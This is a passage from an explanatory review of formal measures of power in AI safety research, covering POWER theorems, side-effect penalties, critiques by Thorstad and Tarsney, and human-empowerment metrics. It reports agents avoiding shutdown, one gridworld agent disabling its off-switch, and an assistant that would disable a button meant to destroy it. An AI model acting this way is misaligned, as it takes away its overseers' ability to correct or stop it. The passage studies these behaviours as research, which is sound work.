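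Exact copies are rare in complicated environments, but for agents that care only about their long-run average reward, the copy need only cover the states or cycles in which the agent can end up. Modellers usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could also stay for ever in any of 1,000 other states, and all the rewards differ, shutdown has the highest reward in only one of every 1,001 permutations of those rewards. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man with the usual scoring removed. When a ghost to the left is about to kill the player, going another way is better under most reward functions.

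However, the option with more POWER is not always the best choice. For example, a very patient traveller might want to settle in one of three cities, where only the cities have rewards. One road leads to an airport with flights to all three, and another leads more directly to two of them. The airport has a POWER of about 3/4 and the other road about 2/3, but the airport is the better choice only if the best city is the one the other road doesn't reach, which happens a third of the time. Turner and colleagues use an example like this to prove that seeking POWER can be a detour for most goals.

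### Penalties for changing what is attainable

The idea of judging a state by the rewards an agent could attain from it had already appeared in research on side effects. A robot carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way because its designers never thought to mention vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed charging the agent for making states harder to reach:

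d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ<sub>x</sub> max(reach(s′; x) − reach(s; x), 0)

Here s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, and |S| is the number of states. The value of reach(s; x) lies between 0 and 1 and increases with how quickly and reliably the agent can get from s to x.

In one of their gridworlds, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer route pushes it aside. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, gives both routes the maximum penalty. Even after moving the box aside, the agent can't return exactly to the baseline, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. Relative reachability penalizes the corner route more because it puts more states out of reach, which gives the agent a reason to take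 the longer route.

The choice of baseline matters as much as it did for Dahl. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent has a reason to take sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it, because eating it is irreversible. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent that earns a reward for saving a vase has a reason to break it afterwards, because the vase would have broken in that world. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes both incentives.

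Attainable utility preservation replaces reachability with attainable reward. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, which appeared at a conference in 2020, gave the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. If Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the most it could achieve on auxiliary goal i after action a, and ∅ means doing nothing, its adjusted reward is

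R<sub>AUP</sub>(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ<sub>i</sub> |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)| / Σ<sub>i</sub> Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)

Suppose the agent could achieve 10 and 20 on two auxiliary goals if it waits, and 4 and 23 if it acts. The changes, 6 and 3, add up to 9, which is divided by the waiting total of 30, so with λ = 0.67 the penalty for acting is 0.2. Gains count as well as losses because, if only losses counted, an agent that expected its operators to switch it off could hide from them without any penalty.

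The auxiliary goals did not have to resemble what the designers wanted. In the gridworld with the box, five random reward functions were enough to keep the agent from pushing the box into the corner. This suggests that an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to achieve others, which also makes an average such as POWER informative.

The method had more trouble in another gridworld, where operators shut the agent down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. The basic version of the agent disabled the switch. The penalty compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step, and the two are nearly equal because the agent can still disable the switch after waiting. With an auxiliary goal of staying on and γ = 0.996, the penalty measures a change of 1, although the difference between staying on and being off is 250. Simulating several more steps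 of inaction reveals the larger difference but requires a model of the environment.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, presents this penalty alongside the work on POWER. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three obstacles to using it: the agent must work out an optimal policy for every auxiliary goal, nobody has a principled way to choose λ, and the method does not guarantee any particular rate of harm. The paper keeps the form of the penalty but allows any scoring function in place of the Q-values, so the penalty still makes agents cautious but no longer has to measure power. It also adjusts λ during use to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

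### What an argument about AI risk needs

Turner and colleagues went beyond their theorem when they conjectured that very patient optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorem gives little support to such fears. He separates three claims:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
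- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue it.
- They would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded.

Arguments for catastrophic risk need the last claim. Thorstad would find more money useful for many purposes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that avoids shutdown may likewise have no interest in ruling anyone. The theorem is even compatible with an agent that seeks POWER by shutting itself down, if it values shutdown most.

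*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) raises two further objections. In the first, designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that going there is best under most permutations. With five other final states, a single shutdown state is best in one permutation out of six, while a Dreamland of 100 states is best in 95% of permutations.

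Dreamland gives designers an easy way to make agents harmless if agents would choose it. If they wouldn't, because one harmless dream is much like another, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. A defender of the theorem could plausibly reply that most real goals concern the outside world, but that is the kind of assumption about goals that the permutations were supposed to make unnecessary.

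The problem also affects POWER as a measure. If an analyst splits an agent's only final state into ten that differ in some trivial detail, and draws a separate reward for each, the agent's POWER rises from 0.5 to 0.91 even though its situation has not changed.

Thorstad's other objection is that we can learn little about any actual agent from permutations of its values. An agent acts on the values it has, and other arrangements of them matter only if it could easily have ended up with them. Somebody who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most permutations of a decent person's values favour a crime, but that doesn't make the person likely to commit one. Training may similarly make some reward functions far more likely than others.

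Turner and colleagues accept part of this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, but add that it may still be hard to find a reward function without bad incentives. Turner now calls the focus on optimal policies "misleading as an alignment frame" on his website.

He prefers a later paper with Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which drops the assumption that agents behave optimally. Its result requires only that changing some setting, such as the reward function used in training, would redirect the agent from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. This makes the result relevant to many more systems. But the argument still relies on counting possible settings, so Thorstad's point about designers also applies to it.

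His own evidence that training will instil good values is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on sensible moral grounds. But a model that gives the right answer in a conversation may still behave badly during a long task, and testing deployed models is a better way to find out than asking them questions or proving theorems.

### Comparing sets of lotteries

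The objections to POWER largely concern averaging and counting. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) compares power without averaging. He considers finite decision trees, in which an agent's choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. One position gives at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery that the other offers. This resembles Oberman's dominance order, but uses lotteries over final outcomes instead of futures.

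Tarsney then asks what an agent with randomly generated goals would choose. He assumes only that the random process favours no outcome in advance, rules out no pattern of preferences, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Four ways of comparing positions give different results:

| Position 1 has more power than position 2 if | A random agent choosing between them |
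|---|---|
| It offers all the same lotteries and more | Is more likely to choose 1 |
| Its lotteries extend beyond those of 2 in every direction | Almost certainly chooses 1 |
| It offers all the same lotteries and more, after a relabelling of outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose 1 as 2 |
| Its lotteries extend beyond those of 2 in every direction, after a relabelling | Is more likely to choose 1 |

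The second comparison is the most demanding. Suppose position 2 gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, while position 1 lets the agent raise any one of them to 1/2 and leaves 1/4 for each of the others. Any agent that cares about the outcome does better in position 1 and would give up something to get there. For example, if an agent values the outcomes at 0, 0.5 and 1, position 2 is worth 0.5 and position 1 is worth 0.625, so it would accept up to a 20% risk of the worst outcome to move to position 1.

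Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then the comparison often gives no answer. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict the choices of random agents under his assumptions. With four outcomes, his proof compares these two positions:

| Position | Agent happy with any outcome but one | Agent happy with only one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Can rule out one outcome; the other three are equally likely | 1 | 1/3 |
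| Can raise one outcome to 1/2; the other three have 1/6 each | 5/6 | 1/2 |

An easily pleased agent wants to avoid the one disaster, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one success. If each outcome's value is an independent random number between 0 and 1, both positions are worth 0.6 on average, so they would score equally on an average of the kind used in POWER. A slightly different distribution could give either one the higher score.

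Tarsney concludes that the claim about power-seeking contains "a non-trivial grain of truth" but may have little predictive value. It is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no other position can be worth more, whatever the agent wants. It is much less predictive in a world of many competing actors, where seeking power is risky and requires an agent to give up other things it values. Tarsney's view is closer to Thorstad's than their titles suggest, since he does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will look like random draws.

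### Power over other players' mistakes

One person can have absolute power without leaving others with less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the order. Once they want different toppings and stop deferring, one person can get her choice only if the others can't prevent it.

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), which Jacob Stavrianos and Turner wrote under their forum names, midco and TurnTrout, defines a player's POWER as the most she could expect to get, averaged over her possible goals, while everyone else's strategy stays fixed. It then proves a theorem about complete conflict, in the form of constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total c. The players' POWER adds up to at least c, and the sum equals c exactly when the players are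 in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only her own strategy.

Rock-paper-scissors is an example, with 1 point for a win and half a point each for a draw. If both players always choose rock, either could win every time by switching to paper, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than half a point, and the total falls to 1. The general proof is that a player's best reply earns at least as much as her present strategy, and the rewards from the present strategies add up to c, so total POWER is at least c.

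As players improve, their total POWER therefore shrinks towards the fixed prize. Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the comments that a measure should not show more total power when everybody plays badly. Turner replied that bad play does give opponents something to exploit. Turner has a point, since a competent opponent could beat either of two beginners at chess. But the extra power disappears as soon as the other side notices its mistake, so someone monitoring lasting power would do better to use guaranteed value, which assumes the worst about the other players.

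### A "human" and an "AI" on nine squares

Most relations between people and AI systems lie between complete conflict and complete agreement. Edouard Harris and colleagues studied this range with two agents on a three-by-three grid. The agents could stand on the same square, so neither could block the other, and there were 81 combinations of positions. The "human" agent first learned the best policy for each of its possible goals while the "AI" moved at random. The AI then learned the best response to each of the human's policies, which stayed fixed. This order represents an AI that learns much faster than people do.

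When both agents always had the same goal, they had equal POWER in every combination of positions. The human agent's POWER was slightly higher with the AI in the centre and the human agent in a corner (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914), because the AI could make better use of the central square for both of them.

With unrelated goals, the human agent instead had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner. Across the 81 combinations, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5, so positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. Harris and colleagues call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". They then mixed the two cases by giving the agents identical goals some of the time and unrelated goals otherwise. The correlation in POWER stayed negative until the correlation between the agents' rewards reached about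 0.2. That threshold depends on how the goals are mixed, and even when rewards are highly correlated, the AI's favourite outcome can be the human's worst.

The agents conflict even though they can walk through each other, because each goal assigns a separate random reward to each of the 81 combinations of positions. Each agent's reward therefore depends on where the other stands. If the human agent's rewards depended only on its own square, the AI could not affect its POWER. The experiment shows that agents with unrelated goals can compete for control over things that affect both their rewards, but not that unrelated goals always lead to conflict.

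The human agent also keeps using policies it learned while the AI moved at random. Its score reflects what an unprepared person could achieve, and someone who learned to anticipate the AI might do considerably better.

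## An AI assistant and its user: three ways to score a person's power

An AI assistant is supposed to serve somebody else's goals, but it can still change what people are able to do. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. This increases the manager's power and reduces that of the rest of the team, who find it harder to meet.

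Other cases are harder to judge. Oberman describes a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she can't work out the route alone. While the assistant works, she reaches every destination as reliably as before. Goal-attainment power, which scores how many possible goals a person could attain and how reliably, would show no loss. Her guaranteed value, the best result she can secure whatever the assistant does, has fallen. Empowerment, the information her actions can carry to later states, doesn't depend on where she wants to go.

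### Counting goals and chances

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes that AI systems try to increase people's goal-attainment power. A system would try to make people able to get whatever they might want, so it would not have to guess what they do want. In a small test, an AI agent shared a grid with a person shut behind a locked door. The agent didn't know which square the person wanted to reach, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

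The calculation starts with a list of possible goals. Each goal is a set of states in which the person would have what she wants. Her capability C for a goal depends on the current state s:

- C(s) = 1 if s is already in the goal.
- C(s) = 0 if the situation has ended outside the goal.
- Otherwise, C(s) = γ × the average of C(s′) over the possible next states s′.

The discount factor γ makes a goal count for less the longer it takes to reach, so C is the discounted probability that the person would attain the goal if she tried. The probabilities come from a model of how she would behave, including her mistakes and the things she doesn't know. A winning lottery number that the player doesn't know therefore adds almost nothing to C, although it does add to POWER.

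Her power, in bits, is

I = log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>g</sub> C<sub>g</sub><sup>ζ</sup>

where the sum covers all the listed goals g. Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty scores log<sub>2</sub> k. The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much reliability matters. Leaving out the discount, and treating each outcome as one goal, the formula gives:

| What the person can do | Score at ζ = 1 | Score at ζ = 2 |
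|---|---|---|
| Choose between two certain outcomes | 1 | 1 |
| Choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing, and one outcome is certain | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing, and four outcomes are equally likely | 0 | −2 |

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, argue for ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetric. With k possible outcomes, a person with full control scores log<sub>2</sub> k, and one whose outcome depends entirely on chance scores −log<sub>2</sub> k. But this choice makes zero hard to interpret. The person choosing between coin tosses has some control, yet she scores zero, the same as someone whose outcome is fixed. The two people who cannot affect their outcomes differ by 2 bits, because at ζ = 2 the score measures how predictable a person's outcome is as well as how much control she has over it.

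### The axioms behind the formula

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from conditions that a score should satisfy:

- The score depends only on the capabilities and rises with each of them. Unreachable goals add nothing, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which of them ranks higher. The score must then be an increasing function of a sum, Σ f(C).
- Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score. Chances of 0.9 and 0.1 must beat two chances of 0.5, so f has to curve upwards.
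- Delaying every goal equally doesn't change any ranking. If all the capabilities shrink by the same factor, the larger sum must stay larger, which leaves only f(C) = C<sup>ζ</sup>, up to a constant factor. The upward curve means that ζ is above 1.
- Scores for unrelated choices add up. Someone who can pick any of 4 meals and any of 8 films has 32 combinations, and her score should be 2 + 3 = 5 bits. Only a logarithm does this.

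The second condition is the most open to dispute. Suppose there are two trades. In one society, a woman is certain to get into her family's trade and can never enter the other. In a second society, she has an even chance of getting into whichever trade she tries. At ζ = 2 she scores 0 in the first society and −1 in the second, so by this measure she has more power in the first, though many people would say she has more in the second.

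The axioms constrain the recursion for C less tightly. They allow a family of formulas, and Heitzig and Potham say they picked the simplest.

### When more options reduce power

A person who makes mistakes can have too many options. Suppose an assistant offers several buttons, each leading to a different outcome, and the person is nine times as likely to press the one she wants as any particular wrong one. She gets what she wants 90% of the time with two buttons, but only 37.5% of the time with 16.

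| Buttons | Chance of the intended outcome | Goal-attainment power, ζ = 2 | Empowerment without mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 1.34 | 3 |
| 16 | 0.38 | 1.17 | 4 |
| 32 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 5 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0 | 6 |

Eight buttons are best for her. Heitzig and Potham contrast this with empowerment, which keeps rising with the number of buttons. But the contrast depends on how an analyst models her mistakes. If the analyst treats them as noise between her intention and the outcome, like the agent's slips on the grid, her empowerment also peaks, at about 0.82 bits with five buttons.

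The same reasoning explains when an assistant should ask for confirmation. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, a failed confirmation sends her back to the start, and each step of delay reduces her capability by 1%. Her capability is 0.89 if the assistant obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two, so it should ask only once.

### Adding up several people

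Because helping one person can harm others, Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's scores into an aggregate:

P = −log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>h</sub> 2<sup>−ξI<sub>h</sub></sup>

Here I<sub>h</sub> is person h's score, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the aggregate penalises inequality. For two people at ξ = 1:

| Individual scores | Aggregate |
|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.68 |
| 4 and 0 | −0.09 |
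| 30 and 1 | Just under 1 |

The first three rows each total 4 bits, but the aggregate falls as the split becomes less equal. The last row shows how strong this penalty is. If two people start with 2 bits each and one drops to 1, no gain for the other can restore the aggregate.

This protection weakens as the number of people grows. At ξ = 1, taking away one person's last choice between two options lowers her score from 1 bit to 0. No gain for one other person who also started with 1 bit can justify this, but gains for two such people can. For example, three people with 1 bit each have an aggregate of −0.58, while scores of 0, 3 and 3 give −0.32. In general, the rule protects a person against the gains of up to 2<sup>ξ</sup> − 1 others. Protecting her against the gains of a million others would require a ξ of about 20, which would make the aggregate depend almost entirely on whoever had the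 least power.

The aggregate also falls whenever someone joins the group, even if nobody else loses power. One person with 2 bits gives an aggregate of 2, two such people give 1, and four give 0. An analyst therefore can't use it to compare groups of different sizes, such as a village and a city.

A more serious limitation for detecting concentrated power is that one person's gain never lowers the aggregate unless someone else loses power. If one person goes from 10 bits to 30 while everyone else stays the same, the aggregate rises slightly. The aggregate also leaves out the AI's own power. Heitzig and Potham point out that an assistant could share all its research with people and still gain more power than they do, if it alone could understand some of the findings. They also leave for later work how much one person can affect another's power.

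### A board of useless switches

Unlike empowerment, Heitzig and Potham's measure requires a list of goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show what can go wrong without such a list. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps to act, and an assistant can respond in two ways.

In the first, the assistant gives her a board of seven switches and blocks every route to her goals. She can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences and her empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 512 = 9 bits. In the second, the assistant freezes the switches and opens the routes. She can go to any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or stay where she is, so there are 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible sequences and her empowerment is 3.70 bits.

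| | Switch board | Real help |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goals she can attain | None | All four |
| Goal-attainment power | Minus infinity | 2 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 | 2 bits |

An assistant that maximised her empowerment would give her the board. The gap grows without limit as the board gets more switches or she gets more time. An app with hundreds of display settings but no working "send" button would have the same fault.

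The last row is a quantity that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues introduce to connect the two measures. Goal revelation is the mutual information between a person's goal and the sequence of states that follows. It measures how much an observer could learn about her goal by watching what happened. With four equally likely goals, that is at most 2 bits. The observer learns all 2 bits when she has real help, because where she goes reveals her goal, and learns nothing with the board, because what the observer sees doesn't depend on her goal.

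They prove that these quantities always come in a fixed order:

floor from goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from her actual actions ≤ empowerment

- Her goal can affect events only through her actions, so events can't reveal more about the goal than her actions convey.
- Empowerment is the most information that any behaviour could convey, and her actual behaviour is one of the possibilities.
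- If she usually attains her goal, an observer can guess it from the outcome and will usually be right. Fano's inequality, a standard result that links the error rate of a guess to the information behind it, turns this into a minimum number of bits.

For N equally likely goals, no two of which the same sequence of states can satisfy, the floor is

B = log<sub>2</sub> N − h(e) − e log<sub>2</sub>(N − 1), with e = 1 − 2<sup>I</sup>/N

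where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If e exceeds (N − 1)/N, the error rate of a random guess, the floor is zero. In the example with real help, I is 2 bits, so e is zero and the floor is 2 bits, the highest possible value.

A person must have at least 2 bits of empowerment to be certain of attaining whichever of four such goals she chooses. If her empowerment falls below 2 bits, at least one goal she might have wanted is no longer guaranteed. High empowerment, however, does not prove that she can attain whichever goal she wants.

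Goal-attainment power gives a good result in this example because the list contains four useful goals and no patterns of switches. Heitzig and Potham recognise that listing some kinds of goal in much more detail than others could distort the score, and they consider avoiding this by treating every state as a goal. In this example, that would again favour the board of switches over real help. The board would score 6 bits because she can produce 64 different patterns with up to three flips, while real help would score 2.3 bits because it lets her reach only five states, including the one she starts in. The measure improves on empowerment here because somebody has judged which goals are worth listing.

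### Swapped buttons

Goal revelation also has a weakness. Suppose a person has two possible goals and a button for each. Each button brings about its labelled outcome 90% of the time and otherwise produces a failure that looks the same for both. Now somebody swaps the wires, so that each button brings about the other's labelled outcome 90% of the time.

| | Correct wiring | Swapped wiring |
|---|---|---|
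| Goal revelation | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Chance of getting what she wants | 90% | 0 |
| Floor from goal attainment, ζ = 1 | 0.53 bits | 0 |

An observer who knows about the swap can still tell what she wanted, because she reliably gets the other thing. Empowerment also stays the same, because the two buttons still have distinguishable effects. An assistant trained to increase either quantity would therefore have no reason to correct the wiring.

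The score of zero assumes that she keeps pressing the labelled button. If she noticed the swap and adjusted, her chance of success would return to 90%. Empowerment measures what she could do once she learned how the device works, while goal-attainment power measures what she would do given her present understanding. For a light switch the two measures differ for a few seconds, but for a complicated AI system they might differ for years.

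### Fifty thousand random states

These examples are deliberately extreme. To see how often the measures disagree in ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions, each leading to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. Any of the outcomes could be her goal, and she always took the action most likely to produce it.

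On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of goal revelation and a floor of 0.274 bits. This order held in all 50,000 states. Most of the information an observer missed was lost because, by chance, different actions often led to the same outcome. A smaller part was lost because different goals called for the same action, which happened in a third of the states.

In 57.8% of the environments, the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation. In 41.8%, the state with the highest floor had the most goal revelation. The floor ranks states exactly as goal-attainment power does in this simulation. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so the agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they compare such figures to a coin flip. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for goal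 revelation.

However, the simulation favoured agreement. Every outcome was a goal, so there were no useless switches, and nobody had swapped the buttons. Agreement also fell as the researchers added actions and outcomes, and a real assistant has far more of both.

### A floor from usage logs

To calculate goal-attainment power, an analyst has to know how likely a person would be to attain goals she isn't pursuing. Records of an assistant's use don't contain this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a second floor under goal revelation, which needs only two figures from the logs. Let p be the share of sessions in which users attain the goal they are pursuing, and q the average share of all listed goals that a session satisfies, whether or not anyone was pursuing them. Then goal revelation is at least

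p log<sub>2</sub>(p/q) + (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This compares users' success rate with the rate at which goals come about anyway. It also works when a session can satisfy several goals at once. With ten listed goals:

| Users who attain their goal | Goals satisfied per session | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 1.97 bits |
| 80% | 4 | 0.48 bits |
| 40% | 1 | 0.45 bits |
| 10% | 1 | 0 |
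| 0% | 1 | 0.15 bits |

In the second row, users succeed as often as in the first, but their success is weaker evidence of their influence because the assistant does so much in every session. In the last row, the users never get what they want, but the floor is still above zero because constant failure is also informative. A monitor therefore has to check that p is larger than q before treating a floor above zero as good news.

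The logs must also record what each user was trying to do and whether it happened. The formula assumes that all the listed goals are equally common, but real requests are not, so an analyst would have to reweight the sessions. A harder problem is that users may stop asking for the kinds of tasks an assistant keeps refusing or failing at, and those sessions then disappear from the logs. The success rate could then rise while the users' power shrank. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn against training a system on this figure, since that would give the system an incentive to distort it.

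### Power at the assistant's pleasure

The driver who depends on her assistant still scores high on goal-attainment power, because the calculation uses the assistant's actual behaviour. Heitzig and Potham give an example with two buttons, one that pauses an assistant and one that destroys it. A person has 100 bits of power with the assistant's help and 90 without. An assistant that maximised her long-term power would leave the pause button working if the chance of her pressing it was less than about one in eleven. It would disable the destroy button unless she was very unlikely to use it. On this measure, she has more power if she can't get rid of the assistant. Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging such dependence by making the assistant assume that it might break down or turn against people.

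Oberman builds the possibility of bad behaviour into the measure itself. A person's guaranteed value is

W<sub>u</sub> = max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>σ</sub> V<sub>u</sub>(π, σ)

where π is her plan, σ is the adviser's choice of messages, and V<sub>u</sub> is the result according to her utility function u, which says how much she values each action in each state. She picks the plan whose worst result is best.

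Suppose a translator makes ten difficult decisions a day and would get all of them right on her own. She accepts an assistant's suggestion without checking in three of them. The assistant could make all three wrong, so her guaranteed value is 7. If she accepts six without checking, it falls to 4. With a good assistant, she still gets all ten right in both cases.

Oberman defends this by appealing to the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them arbitrarily, whether or not that person does so. The classic example is a slave with a benevolent master. For the adviser, Oberman uses a different measure, which is how far its messages could move events from the course they would take without it. He wants an adviser's power to include its capacity to do damage, but a person's power to reflect what she can still secure. The adviser's measure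 is close to Dahl's subtraction, with the person's unadvised behaviour as the baseline.

### Four requirements

Oberman sets four requirements for a measure of power in this setting:

1. It doesn't depend on a probability distribution over goals.
2. It measures the ability to change outcomes, not how good the available outcomes happen to be.
3. An adviser's power is zero if its messages have no effect. If the person always obeys, it equals the power of an agent that acts directly.
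4. Subtracting one score from another shows how much the person has lost.

The dominance order, which compares the futures that two positions allow, meets the first requirement without assuming any particular goals. Oberman describes each future by the share of discounted time the person would spend in each state taking each action. Because any utility is a weighted sum of those shares, the ranking holds for every utility function. But the order doesn't give positions scores that can be subtracted, and it can't rank the switch board against real help, because each allows sequences that the other doesn't.

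Oberman is right that POWER fails the first two requirements, since it averages over a distribution of goals and counts luck as power.

He thinks that empowerment fails only the fourth, because a person can't learn from a loss in bits what she can no longer get. The switch board supports his view, since she could gain 5.3 bits by moving to it yet lose all four of her goals. But we can subtract empowerment scores, as Yang and colleagues did for bystanders, and a large enough fall proves that she has lost control over something.

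Oberman calls goal-attainment power the closest alternative to his own measure but doesn't score it on the four requirements. It would have trouble meeting the first two. The list of goals works much like a distribution, because every listed goal gets equal weight and adding variants of one goal gives it more. The measure also counts luck, since a goal that already holds has a capability of 1. If eight of the listed goals are comforts such as being warm, dry and fed, a prisoner in a comfortable cell scores 3 bits without being able to do anything. Yang and colleagues make the related point that measures of reachability can stay the same when a state remains accessible only because somebody else brings it about. The 2025 version of goal-attainment power avoids the prisoner's problem by using a list in which exactly one goal comes true in any course of events.

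Goal-attainment power also conflicts with the dominance order. A menu of 16 buttons allows everything a menu of eight allows, so the order ranks it at least as high. But the person who makes mistakes has less goal-attainment power with 16. The results Oberman proves for every measure that respects the order therefore don't automatically apply to goal-attainment power.

### What guaranteed value needs

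Guaranteed value also has trouble meeting the second requirement. If a person values one place at 0.9 and five others at 0.5 or less, her guaranteed value is higher when she is stuck in the first than when she can choose freely among the five. Oberman can reply that a person's power is the whole family of guaranteed values, one for every possible utility function, which leaves the two positions unranked. But to get a single number he has to use her actual utility function, and that number again reflects how pleasant her situation is.

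Subtraction removes some of this luck, but not all of it, because only what is equally pleasant before and after cancels out. Oberman's index of loss compares what the person could have attained alone at the start with what she can attain now. Suppose a hiker has an adviser who never says anything and enough food for four days, with each day worth 1. Ignoring the discount, she can attain 4 on Monday and 2 on Wednesday, so the index shows a loss of 2 that the adviser did not cause. A fairer baseline would be what she could have attained on Wednesday if she had never had an adviser.

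The measure also needs information that the others don't:

- **What the person wants.** Oberman uses her goals at the start, so an adviser that changes her goals falls outside the model.
- **How much she relies on the adviser.** A single number stands for the share of her behaviour that follows the advice, although people trust an assistant more on some subjects than on others.
- **What she could do alone.** The baseline stays fixed, but the driver's sense of direction gets worse as she stops using it.

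Measuring power by the worst case also has drawbacks. Two assistants with the same influence leave a person with the same guaranteed value, even if one has been reliable for years and the other has not. In Oberman's model, the person's plan also can't use what the advice says, and the adviser could always recommend what she would have done anyway, so her guaranteed value with an adviser is never higher than it would be alone. The measure therefore leaves out real gains, such as when a traveller learns that a bridge is closed and plans a better route.

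An analyst who doesn't know a user's utility function could still calculate her goal-attainment power twice, once using what the assistant actually does and once using the worst it could do. The 2025 version of the measure bases the score on what the assistant actually does and uses a worst case only for the person's expectations. Heitzig and Potham model her as expecting the worst action that the assistant has not ruled out by a binding commitment, which gives the assistant a reason to make commitments, for example by labelling its buttons honestly. If a person can attain any of eight goals with her assistant's help but only two if it does its worst, her score is 3 bits by the first calculation and 1 bit by the second. She has the other 2 bits of power only as long as the assistant cooperates.

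## Tracking power in the AI industry and among AI users

Calculating goal-attainment power or guaranteed value requires a model of one person's situation. Nobody has such models for a whole industry or for hundreds of millions of users, so researchers who track power in AI rely on cruder measures, such as companies' shares of computing capacity or the proportion of conversations in which people let a model decide for them.

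### The AI Power Disparity Index

In 2025 a group of researchers proposed an AI Power Disparity Index, to show how power shifts over time among the main groups involved in AI. The proposal starts with four groups, with examples such as these:

| Group | Bases | Means | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | Teaching and research | Training AI researchers, shaping peer review | Companies' research priorities |
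| Civil society | Its own data, public attention, policy expertise | Audits, lawsuits, advocacy | Whether companies follow standards |
| Technology sector | Money, data, computing power, AI expertise | Hiring academics, funding research, lobbying | Which laws governments pass |
| Governments | Public budgets, legal authority | Regulation, buying AI | What companies may do |

The index would use six entries to describe each group's power over each other group: bases, means, scope, degree, cost to the first group and cost to the second. These entries come from Dahl and Harsanyi, though Dahl calls degree "amount". Four groups make 12 ordered pairs, which require 72 entries. If the technology sector were split into ten companies, as the designers suggest it could be, the index would have 936 entries.

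Few of these entries have a measurable indicator so far. One example is the number of press releases a company issues, which indicates its means of influencing the political agenda. Degree is the hardest entry to fill in, because it requires knowing what a government would have done if no company had lobbied it.

The proposal recommends the Delphi method for these choices. Experts from all four groups would answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own until the answers stopped changing. The experts would decide on the list of groups, the indicators, the data sources and how to judge whether scores are comparable. The organisers would then follow a ten-step handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, consulting the experts again where necessary. They would choose weights in the sixth step. The proposal completes only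 the first step, the theoretical framework, so it contains no data, weights or scores.

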